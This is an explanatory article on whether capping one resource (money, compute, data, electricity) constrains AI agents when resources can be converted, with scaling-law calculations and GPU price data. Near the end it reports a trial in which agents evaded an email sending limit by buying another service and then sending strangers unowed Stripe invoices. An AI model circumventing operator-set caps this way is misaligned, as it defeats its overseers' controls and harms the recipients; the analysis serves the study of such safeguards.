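# Convertibility of resources as an objection to caps on any single resource

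## What the objection claims

A resource cap is an upper limit on how much of a resource an actor may hold, acquire or use. Election laws cap what candidates may spend, arms treaties cap how many warships or missiles a state may keep, and companies that run AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one) cap the money or computing power an agent may use. The convertibility objection holds that capping a single resource achieves little, because an actor can exchange one resource for another, or use more of one and less of another. The strength of the objection depends on exactly what the objector means and on how much an actor loses in the exchange.

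### Why cap resources without knowing the goal

Some caps guard against ordinary overspending. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system of four AI agents, two of which got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days, which cost $47,000. A spending limit would have stopped the loop sooner, and whoever set it would not have needed to work out what the agents were trying to do. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 budget overruns by AI agents.

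The more ambitious case for caps concerns agents that pursue their goals competently. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It has reason to seek computing power to run its algorithms and money to buy chess books and tutors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), named the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom includes acquiring resources among these aims. Arbel, Goldstein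 and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that an agent running a vending machine, one keeping a factory's inventory and one searching for new drugs all need money, energy and, above all, computing power, since an AI cannot run without it. Whoever controls those resources can therefore constrain the agent, whatever its goal.

Some writers dispute the prediction about behaviour. In the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly selected desires would do, and concluded that it is no more likely than not to choose to acquire resources. One reply is that Gallow's models leave out the actions at issue, which are those that put an agent in a better position for later. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that extra resources can become useful, depending on the system and its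 constraints, but deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power.

The case for a cap can hold despite this dispute, because it rests on the weaker claim that an agent with more resources can do more. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) builds that claim into a mathematical model in which extra resources never reduce the actions open to the agent. If an agent does not seek more than it has, a cap set above its needs does not hinder it.

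### From a finite stock to a bound on harm

The simplest safety argument for a cap is arithmetical. Suppose an agent starts with R units of a resource, each harmful act i uses up rᵢ units, and no act does more than k units of harm per unit of resource. Then

total harm ≤ k(r₁ + r₂ + …) ≤ kR.

An agent that starts with 1,000 dollars and can do at most 3 dollars of damage with each dollar can do at most 3,000 dollars of damage in total.

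The second inequality holds only if the agent never gains resources. An agent that starts with 1,000 dollars, buys goods for 600, sells them for 900 and does this ten times has spent 6,000 dollars. Benson-Tilsen and Soares allow for such gains, since actions in their model can consume, produce or merely require resources. They call a course of action a "cheap lunch" if it needs some resources to get started but leaves the agent with no permanent loss. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. They prove that when a cheap lunch lets the agent reach a better outcome than it otherwise could, every optimal plan includes some resource-producing action, even in a part of the world to which the agent is indifferent.

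Ye and Tan avoid this fault by limiting total use over time instead of the starting stock. Their contract gives each resource i its own budget bᵢ and requires cumulative consumption cᵢ(t) to stay at or below bᵢ at every time t. Income does not reset the count. Their sample budget includes 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), 50 calls to outside services and 5 dollars.

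The first inequality still holds only if every harmful act uses some of the capped resource. An act that costs no dollars adds nothing to the sum, however much harm it does, so no finite k can account for that harm. The convertibility objection begins with such acts.

### The objection step by step

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. What an agent can achieve depends on several resources.
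2. The cap limits one of them, or one way of obtaining it.
3. The agent can get what the capped resource would have given it from somewhere else, at a price it can afford.
4. An agent that pursues a goal competently will do this when the cap gets in its way.
5. So the cap reduces what the agent can achieve by no more than the price of the detour.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) supports premise 4 by predicting that an intelligent system will treat barriers to improving itself as problems to solve. The premise fails for runaway loops, where the agents are not trying to get around anything. Ye and Tan gave a pair of agents 70 programming problems twice, once with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. With the limits, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60.0 to 52.9 percent, but the difference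 was not statistically significant. The token limit cannot explain the whole effect, since the number of rounds also differed and the limited agents saw how much budget they had left. But crude limits plainly reduce waste, and the objection gives no reason to doubt that.

The objection depends mostly on premise 3, and the case for caps helps support that premise. Bostrom expects agents to accumulate resources partly because, with mature technology, they could use matter and energy to serve almost any goal. A resource that is useful for almost anything is also useful for obtaining other resources. An agent can therefore use money or energy to get round a cap on something else, because of the same general usefulness that makes them worth capping.

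However, Bostrom adds that agents without the technology to turn generic resources into what they need may not find the effort worthwhile. The economist Joshua Gans models this kind of trade-off in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). An AI invests θ resources in better technology, which lets it extract r(θ) resources in total, and it stops investing when one more unit would bring in only one more unit. Premise 3 is therefore true to a degree that varies from one pair of resources to the next. Where conversion takes a lot of resources, the conclusion is compatible with a cap that works quite well.

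### Three versions of the objection

Suppose an agent that runs an online shop has 1,000 dollars, a mailing list of 5,000 customers and 100 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is an hour's use of one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI. The agent can buy a GPU-hour for 2 dollars and sell one for 1.50.

The shop's owner caps compute at 100 GPU-hours, and the data centre enforces the cap by refusing to credit the shop's account with any more. The agent has enough money to buy another 500 hours, but it still holds only 100. An enforced cap on holding compute does not fail just because money can buy compute. The owner would hardly need the cap if the agent had no way to get more. The objector therefore has to claim something more specific than that resources are convertible.

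One claim is that the agent can store value in an uncapped resource. Suppose the owner instead caps the shop's cash balance at 1,000 dollars and leaves compute uncapped. The shop takes 600 dollars in new orders, spends the money on 300 GPU-hours as it arrives, and sells the hours some weeks later for 450 dollars, once it has spent some cash and has room under the cap. Its balance never passes 1,000 dollars, yet it carries forward three quarters of the extra earnings. Storage can get around a limit on what an agent holds, but not a limit on total spending, because buying the GPU-hours uses up the allowance.

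The objector may instead mean substitution, where the agent reaches the same result with more of one resource and less of another, without exchanging anything. Suppose the shop, still capped at 100 GPU-hours, wants 200 orders. With 300 GPU-hours, it could get them by tailoring an offer to each of its 1,000 likeliest buyers. Under the cap, it gets them by sending one plain offer to all 5,000 customers. The shop uses no extra compute, so stricter enforcement of the cap would catch nothing. The cap works if the owner wants to save electricity, but not if the owner wants to slow the shop's growth.

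A third complaint is that many rules cover only one way of getting a resource, typically purchases. The shop might instead borrow GPU-hours, accept them as a gift from a supplier, or take them from a badly secured server. Omohundro's 2013 essay lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get resources that others hold, and only trade would normally appear in a record of purchases. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) design a budget system for AI agents, such as a procurement agent allowed to spend at most 500 dollars. They prove that total charges stay within the budget even when messages get lost or programs crash. The proof assumes what they call complete mediation, meaning that the agent has no password or path that bypasses the system's gateway, and it does not extend to covert channels.

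The side-route complaint hardly depends on convertibility. The complaint is that a rule misses some ways of getting the resource, and the remedy is to widen the rule until it covers them all. That may be hard, but it is a single task. Even under a compute rule that wide, the shop could still substitute its mailing list for compute.

### Lossy, one-way and non-rival

A conversion means giving up some of one resource to obtain some of another, and the exchange rate is how much the agent obtains per unit given up. At the shop's prices, a dollar buys half a GPU-hour, and a GPU-hour sells for $1.50. This conversion is lossy, meaning that an agent that reverses it gets back less than it put in. If the agent converts $200 into 100 GPU-hours and back, it has $150, and a second round trip leaves $112.50. Losses of this size make it impractical to store dollars as GPU-hours regularly, but an agent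 that needs to do so only once could tolerate them.

Some conversions are one-way, meaning that they cannot be reversed at any price. Suppose a trade magazine pays the shop 300 dollars for permission to print the shop's mailing list. The shop has traded the list's secrecy for money, and no payment will make the list secret again. An agent cannot use a one-way conversion to store value for later, since it cannot convert the value back. It can still use one to get round a cap once, because substituting one resource for another does not require converting back.

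The shop also still has all 5,000 addresses after selling them to the magazine. A mailing list, like most knowledge, is a non-rival resource, meaning that its holder can use it or pass it on without giving it up. The shop could sell copies to ten buyers and go on writing to the same customers. Dollars and GPU-hours are different, and engineers can make budgets behave as strictly as cash. *Token Budgets* describes budgets for AI agents that the programming language itself stops anyone from copying, spending twice or using after handing them on. That is possible because the budget exists only as an entry in the controlling software. A list of addresses has no such protection once someone has read it. It also has no obvious exchange rate, since the seller parts with none of the addresses.

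These differences complicate the most natural reply to the objection, which is to cap every resource separately. Zhu and Wang do this with a budget that lists limits on money, paid calls, units of risk and other resources. They forbid exchanging one entry for another, such as dollars for units of risk, without a separately authorised conversion contract. This rules out storage within the system, but the agent can still choose its mix of resources below the limits and use any resource not listed. The list could be long, since Arbel and colleagues count legal permissions as resources, such as licences to operate machinery and the right to use a trademark. Separate caps are also rigid. A shop with idle GPU-hours and no cash could not exchange the GPU-hours for cash, even where the trade would harm nobody.

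The alternative is a joint cap, a single limit on a combined measure of several resources, usually a weighted sum. An agent under a joint cap could trade one resource for another freely as long as the total stayed below the limit. Whether that answers the objection depends on how much of one resource an agent must give up to gain another, and on whether one limit can cover all such conversions.

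## How far compute and data replace each other

Researchers have measured the exchange rate between computing power and training data more carefully than that between any other two AI resources. A developer with too little text for a language model can make up for it by training a larger model, which takes more compute. The exchange rate is the extra compute needed for each token saved.

### The scaling law

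A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how well a model will perform from its size and the amount of data. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and people usually call it the Chinchilla law, after the model they trained:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token of unfamiliar text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited resources, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. A, B, α and β are positive constants estimated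 from the training runs. The exponents α and β set how quickly the two terms shrink as N and D grow.

Training compute is about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, roughly two when the model makes its prediction and four when the training program corrects the parameters.

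To find the exchange rate, hold L fixed and let N and D change slightly. The changes in the two terms must then cancel:

(αA/N^α) × dN/N = −(βB/D^β) × dD/D

So for each 1 percent cut in data, the number of parameters must grow by this many percent:

(βB/D^β) / (αA/N^α)

When the ratio is 1, the smaller D and the larger N leave the product ND unchanged, so the cut requires no extra compute. A developer also reaches that loss with the least compute at this point. With less data, the numerator grows, and the denominator shrinks because the model has to be larger. Both changes make the rate worse.

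### Halving the data

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points and found that Hoffmann's team had stopped the fitting procedure too early. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it needs 1.4 trillion tokens and about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The size term is 0.0815, the data term is 0.0752 and the loss is 1.974.

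If the developer has only 700 billion tokens, the data term grows by a factor of 2^0.3658, or 1.29, to 0.0969. To keep the loss at 1.974, the size term has to fall by the same amount, 0.0217, to 0.0598. That requires (0.0815/0.0598)^(1/0.3478) = 2.44 times as many parameters, or about 170 billion. Compute changes by a factor of 2.44 × ½ = 1.22, so the developer replaces half the data with 22 percent more compute.

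Further cuts are much more expensive:

| Data kept | Parameters needed | Training compute | Extra parameters for the next 1% cut in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 billion | 1× | 0.97% |
| 50% | 170 billion | 1.22× | 1.7% |
| 25% | 1.04 trillion | 3.7× | 4.1% |
| 20% | 3.4 trillion | 9.6× | 6.7% |
| 15% | 116 trillion | about 250× | 26% |
| 13.4% | no size suffices | no amount suffices | |

The last row follows from the form of the law. Increasing the model's size, even to infinity, does not reduce the data term, so the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β. At about 188 billion tokens, the data term alone is as large as the original model's size and data terms combined. With less text than that, the developer cannot reach a loss of 1.974, however much compute it uses.

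The exact figures are uncertain. With the constants that Hoffmann's team originally estimated, halving the data would take 90 percent more compute instead of 22 percent, and the limit would be 19 percent of the data instead of 13.4 percent. Most of the larger models in the table are also far bigger than any in the original runs, which stopped at a little over 16 billion parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the law's predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widened. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its advice on balancing model size against data.

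The table may also overstate how far extra compute can make up for scarce data. The law adds the two terms separately, which implies that a shortage of text hurts large and small models equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on limited text and found that the shortage hurt larger models more. If so, a developer who responds to scarce data by enlarging the model gains less from the extra compute than the table implies.

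### Reading the same text again

The Chinchilla law assumes that a model is trained on each token only once. A developer short of text can instead train on it for several full passes, called epochs. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) gave the first widely used formula for this. It replaces the token count with an "effective" count in which each further pass adds less than the one before, up to a ceiling. The paper found that training for about four epochs worked nearly as well as training on the same total amount of fresh text. Its formula cannot represent overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

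Researchers corrected this in 2026. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for one to 16 epochs, and compared each repeated run with single-pass runs of the same model. To value a repeated token, they found the amount of fresh text that would have given the same loss. If U is the number of unique tokens, D the total including repeats and U_eq the equivalent amount of fresh text, then the value of a repeated token is

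η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

If a model that reads a billion tokens twice does as well as one that reads 1.9 billion fresh tokens once, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one. In the experiments, each token in the second epoch (the second pass through the data) was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter.

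This means the first halving of the data raises loss less than the Chinchilla law alone implies. The developer with 700 billion tokens can train on them twice, with the same model and compute as before, and end up with only slightly higher loss. Chai and Xiong also fitted a formula for how much repeated text raises loss compared with fresh text. At 20 tokens per parameter, it puts the added loss at about 0.002 bits per byte (the same kind of error, counted per byte of text) when the developer has half the data, 0.012 with a quarter, 0.06 with an eighth and 0.29 with a sixteenth. Each further halving multiplies the added loss by roughly five to seven. These figures come from models hundreds of times smaller than Chinchilla, so they are only a rough guide to it.

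When the amount of unique data is fixed, adding compute past a certain point can make a model worse. Chai and Xiong predicted that, with 500 million unique tokens, a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs would have the lowest loss. Within the range they studied, using more compute for either a larger model or more epochs raised the loss.

That turning point depends on the training method. Chai and Xiong did not use weight decay, a technique that discourages memorising by keeping parameters small. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues trained hundreds of models of up to a billion parameters and found that strong weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent. They also found that many developers would do better with a larger model and fewer passes over the data. In one test with 500 million tokens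 and a fixed compute budget, a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes clearly outperformed one with 700 million trained for ten.

A developer can also use compute to rewrite text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on repeated text and on paraphrases written by another model. They changed the data term of the Chinchilla law to B/(D + ηD′)^β, where D′ counts the repeated or paraphrased tokens and η is the value of each relative to a fresh token. As D′ grows, η falls fast enough that the total gain levels off. For a model of 600 million parameters with 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their constants imply that repetition can add at most the equivalent of about four times the original text. Paraphrasing did better than repetition for models below about 50 million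 parameters and worse for those above about 190 million. For both methods, the maximum gain falls as models grow.

Qin and colleagues found that repeated tokens lose value as the amount of text per parameter increases, while Chai and Xiong found the opposite. Chai and Xiong attribute the difference to method, because they took their values directly from measured runs, while Qin and colleagues calculated theirs from a fitted formula, which can magnify small errors. The direct measurement seems more trustworthy, but neither team tested large models. Both found that the gain from repetition runs out.

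Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a developer could train a model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They combined repetition, stronger safeguards against overfitting, larger models and ensembles, in which several separately trained models pool their predictions. They estimated that, at 200 million tokens, this recipe would eventually match their baseline with 5.17 times less data, which means unlimited compute could replace about four fifths of the data in this case.

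Developers who can buy more text have to divide their money between text and compute. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, showed that the best division is reached when the last dollar spent on each lowers the loss by the same amount. In their example, the total budget stays fixed while text becomes more expensive. When a token costs as much as 10^10 FLOP, which they take as typical of web text, 12 percent of the budget goes to data. The share rises to 63 percent at 10^12 FLOP per token, for licensed collections, and 86 percent at 10^13, for text written by experts. The loss rises from 2.14 to 2.66, so compute only partly makes up for the higher price of text. The direction of these changes is plausible, but Bryant and Liu chose some of the constants for illustration. In their last case, the model trains on its data 1,250 times, far more than the experiments above would support.

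### Spending compute when the model is in use

Running a finished model, called inference, also uses compute. A developer can train a model with less compute and then let it reason for longer or attempt each problem many times.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, put the two uses of compute into one calculation. Training costs 6ND, and making k attempts costs about 2Nk for each token of output. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

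1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model with 70 billion parameters solves a certain problem half the time, a model with 7 billion parameters can make ten attempts using the same amount of compute to run. The smaller model has the same chance of at least one success if each attempt succeeds with a probability of 6.7 percent. If both models train on the same text, the smaller one takes a tenth of the training compute. But someone must be able to recognise the correct answer among the ten, which is easy for a computer program that comes with tests and hard for a business plan.

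Roberts and colleagues fitted their law to 106 models of up to 901 million parameters on eight tasks. Once they counted the cost of repeated attempts, the best plan was a much smaller model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained such models, which beat Chinchilla-style models at equal inference budgets. So extra training text can save compute at inference by making a smaller model sufficient.

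This kind of substitution weakens rules that count only training compute. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, by Osogami (2025), cites the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. This threshold triggers duties for the developer and is not a cap, but a cap measured the same way would have the same weakness. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training thresholds remain useful for a first screening but are not enough on their own.

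The size of the gap depends on how long extra inference keeps helping. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warned that a model trained below a threshold might, with enough inference, match models trained above it, but noted that many of the techniques then in use stopped improving results after a while. A model at the level of GPT-4, released in 2023, might not have been able to make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute. However, researchers can raise such plateaus, and Ord reproduces one result in which performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. The plateau therefore gives a regulator some protection, but it is uncertain for how long.

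The obvious remedy is to count inference compute as well, but Osogami gives several reasons why this is difficult. Separate parties can run copies of the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing about each other. An agent can store the results of one long computation and use them in another, so it is unclear where a single run ends. Agents that keep learning while they work also make it harder to distinguish inference from training. A limit on the total compute of one company's data centre would avoid the need to define a run, but it would not cover copies that other people operate.

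### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can also train a model on the answers of a stronger model that someone else has already built. This is called distillation, and the two models are called the student and the teacher. It replaces the developer's own compute with compute that the teacher's owner used earlier.

In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) calculated the compute needed to distill a teacher model of 685 billion parameters into a student of 8 billion. They estimated that the teacher wrote about 600 million tokens. Producing them takes 2 × 685 billion × 600 million, or 8.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and training the student on them takes 6 × 8 billion × 600 million, or 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP. The total is about 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the same kind of 8-billion-parameter model from scratch takes about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so they conclude that distillation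 is over 2,000 times more efficient.

That comparison is misleading, because the student model had already been fully trained from scratch, and distillation added only about 0.05 percent to the compute. In the same paper, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 10 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. After distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it scored 50.4 percent. Meta's larger Llama 3.3 70B, which took almost nine times as much training compute as the 8B model, scored 22.5 percent. Wani and colleagues guessed the number of distillation tokens from the number of examples, but even ten times as many tokens would have added only about 1 percent to the 8B model's compute.

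If the developer buys the answers over the internet, a cap on the developer's compute would cover even less of the computation used for distillation. In the example above, the teacher's owner would do about 97 percent of that computation on its own machines.

Distillation transfers only part of a stronger model's ability. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with 3 billion parameters was trained on worked solutions from three commercial models. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, rose from 0.76 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. Training on questions and answers without the working raised it only to 3.43 percent. On the harder MATH test, questions and answers alone gave 11.25 percent, and worked solutions gave between 12 and 16 percent. The stronger models' reasoning therefore helped a lot on the easier test but little on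 the harder one, at least for a model this small.

Companies appear to use this route on a large scale. In February, Anthropic (2026) alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is 20 times the 800,000 examples in Wani's calculation. In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations against six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They wrote that the companies had collected billions of tokens, and that distillation had significantly shortened development and cut spending on training. Later that month, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese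 lab of distilling models* that OpenAI had also accused Moonshot.

The accusers are competitors of these companies or agencies of a rival government. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector as a whole. The cases are good evidence that companies will make some effort to obtain a stronger model's answers when the owner tries to stop them, but much weaker evidence of how much compute those answers replaced.

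### What a cap on either one would bound

A cap on training compute limits how good a model a developer can train alone with a given method. Extra text does not get round the cap, because training on it takes compute. With half of Chinchilla's compute, the lowest loss under the Chinchilla law is 1.994 instead of 1.974, even if text is free and unlimited. Compute can replace some data, but not the reverse once the two are in balance, so the convertibility objection fails in this respect.

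A cap on training compute does not limit what a finished model can do with more inference compute, or what a developer can gain through distillation, which means training on the outputs of someone else's model (the teacher). It also does not stop better training methods from getting more out of the same compute. To cover inference, the cap would have to count the compute that every copy of the model uses. Distillation is harder to address because a cap on one developer does not limit other developers' teacher models. A cap on all developers would limit new teacher models but not existing ones.

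A cap on data alone would be looser. The loss could not fall below E + B/D^β, but D would have to include the gains from repeating and paraphrasing data. For small models, a limit of 1 billion unique tokens could therefore be equivalent to a limit of about 5 billion. Larger models would probably gain less.

Counting tokens also misses differences in how useful they are. Training on an estimated 600 million tokens from a strong teacher model raised an 8-billion-parameter model's AIME score by 40 points, although it had already been trained on trillions of ordinary tokens. A regulator could give such tokens a higher weight, but the amount of compute needed to replace even an ordinary token isn't fixed. In the Chinchilla example, halving the data a second time takes 23 times as much extra compute per token saved as halving it the first time.

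## Turning money, compute and electricity into one another

Money, compute and electricity all have market prices, so an actor can look up most of the exchange rates between them. Those prices changed a lot during 2026, and they apply only to actors that sellers will accept as customers.

### From dollars to GPU-hours and back

The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that price from an index of completed rentals in mid-October. The median advertised price was $3.53 an hour. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives one marketplace's list prices for the same month, and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers the newer chips.

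| Chip | Dollars per GPU-hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1.35 | List price, 8 October |
| H100 | 2.73 | List price, 8 October |
| H100 | 2.74 | Completed rentals, 16 October |
| H100 | 3.53 | Median advertised price, 12–18 October |
| H200 | 3.62 | List price, 8 October |
| B200 | 9.52 | Implied price, 28 November |
| B300 | 10.85 | Implied price, 28 November |

A firm can turn GPU-hours back into money by subletting them. If it rents at the advertised $3.53 and sublets at $2.74, it loses 22 percent of what it paid, close to the 25 percent that the invented online shop lost on each round trip. But EconoTimes warns against comparing the two measures directly, and the list price was a cent below the index, so a careful buyer may lose much less.

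Idle time adds to the loss, because an unused GPU-hour can't be saved for later. A firm that pays $2.73 per GPU-hour around the clock and rents the GPU out at $2.74 for 80 percent of the time gets back $2.19 for each hour it pays for. To store value in compute, the firm has to hold a chip or a contract for future hours.

Instead of subletting the chip, the firm can run a model on it and sell the output. Mills reports that one language model, Kolibri, generates about 1,885 tokens a second, or 6.8 million an hour. If the chip rents for $2.73 an hour and is never idle, the seller breaks even at about 40 cents per million tokens. At 60 cents, the seller would take in $4.07 an hour.

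Such margins can vanish quickly. The effective price firms pay for tokens fell 41 percent between March and September, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, using data from Ramp, a corporate spending company. A fall of that size would cut the seller's $4.07 to $2.40, less than the rent. In November alone, the average price fell another 39 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Customers used 79 percent more tokens but spent only 8 percent more.

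Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, concludes that the gap between what AI costs to provide and what companies can charge for it is widening. Phillips is right about the direction, but the token figures probably overstate the fall in what a GPU-hour earns, because Phillips attributes the lower prices partly to cheaper open-source models, which often need less compute per token.

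Mining cryptocurrency with a GPU generally earns far less than renting it out. Bitcoin miners use chips built only for mining Bitcoin, and Ethereum, once the main currency for GPU miners, stopped using mining in 2022. A firm that pays market rates for its GPUs has little reason to mine with them.

### Electricity

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. An hour of use takes perhaps 1.4 kilowatt-hours, including the chip's share of the power for the server and cooling. If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to 14 cents, about a twentieth of the chip's hourly rent of $2.74. The owner of an idle H100 can therefore turn electricity into money by renting out the chip, but someone without a chip cannot turn electricity into compute.

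Computing also cannot be converted back into electricity, because the chip has turned the electricity into heat. If its contract allows, a data centre can sell its electricity instead of using it, but it then gives up the rent. Selling would pay better only if the price rose to almost $2 per kilowatt-hour, which wholesale markets reach only briefly, in severe shortages.

A cap on the electricity supply limits how many chips can run at once. A 14-kilowatt supply can run about ten H100s, however much money their owner has. The owner can get around the cap by renting chips that run on someone else's supply. More efficient chips would also help, and chips could become much more efficient because current ones use far more energy than the physical minimum.

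### How scarcity moves the rates

The spot price for renting a B200, which is the price for immediate use, rose 28 percent between May and November, according to figures from the data firm Silicon Data in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. The price of one-year contracts rose 22 percent, and the price of two-year contracts rose 14 percent.

A rise like this can offset the loss on a round trip. A firm that had secured November's hours at May's spot price and then sublet them for 22 percent less than the going rate would have got back 99 percent of its money. But it could not have known in May that compute would hold its value nearly as well as cash.

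Rental prices can fall just as fast. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that SpaceX, which rents out data centres, cut its price for Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) from $15.50 an hour to about $11. A tenant who had rented at the old price and sublet at the new one would have lost 29 percent. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden surplus in late November. But in the week to 28 November, the price of the B200 rose 4.7 percent while that of the B300 fell 5.7 percent.

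Parekh expects that restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia may temporarily leave more capacity for American developers. If so, limiting one group of buyers makes it easier for everyone else to turn money into compute. Any cap that covers only some actors could have this side effect.

In a bad enough shortage, money may not buy compute at any posted price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent a cluster of GPUs to trying to buy drugs. Financial markets may make converting money into compute more predictable. In August, CME Group (2026), which runs derivatives exchanges, announced plans for futures contracts on H100 and B200 rents, subject to regulatory review. Each contract would represent a month's rent of one chip. A firm could use the contracts to hedge against rising rents, and a cap on the GPU-hours it holds would not count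 the contracts.

### What agents have earned

These prices describe what a competent business could do. AI agents have so far done much worse when they had to find their own customers.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes a trial with seven leading models. Each agent had 72 hours, an unlocked Mac mini, an email address, a Stripe account for taking card payments, and $300 in a real bank account. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

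The agents made 27,053 tool calls and sent 2,797 emails, but attracted only 11 genuine visitors and no users. They earned nothing except $5 that the model Grok 4.5 paid itself. Their combined bank balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20. Inference cost around $2,800 on top of that, or about $400 per agent, which is more than the $300 each started with. Because inference wasn't paid from the bank balances, the $300 limited what an agent could buy but not what it cost to run.

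The agents collected nothing partly because almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the trial, one for more than 40 hours in a row. The researchers also stopped two agents early, after strangers complained about spam, and cancelled all the invoices. The zero is therefore not quite a fair measure of what the agents would have collected without these interventions, although much of any further income might have come from people paying bills they did not owe.

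The trial also shows agents getting round a cap. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 was selling audits of software projects when it reached its email provider's sending limit. It bought a subscription to another email service and sent 113 more messages before that service blocked it too. It then used Stripe to send strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, because Stripe emails invoices to customers itself. Grok did the same on a smaller scale and noted in its reasoning that "this bypasses our email!" Qwen first used money to buy more of the capped resource, then found a substitute for it. Nobody had told either agent to evade limits. This directly supports the objection's premise that an agent pursuing a goal will look for a way round a cap, though the researchers describe it in only two of the seven models.

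There is some evidence that agents can earn. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, cite an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. They also give a condition for when an agent can pay for itself:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The costs on the right are inference, outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. The blogging agent earned at most 10 cents per post, so it broke even only if the five costs together came to no more than that per post. Falling token prices make the condition easier to meet, unless competing agents also drive down the price of the work.

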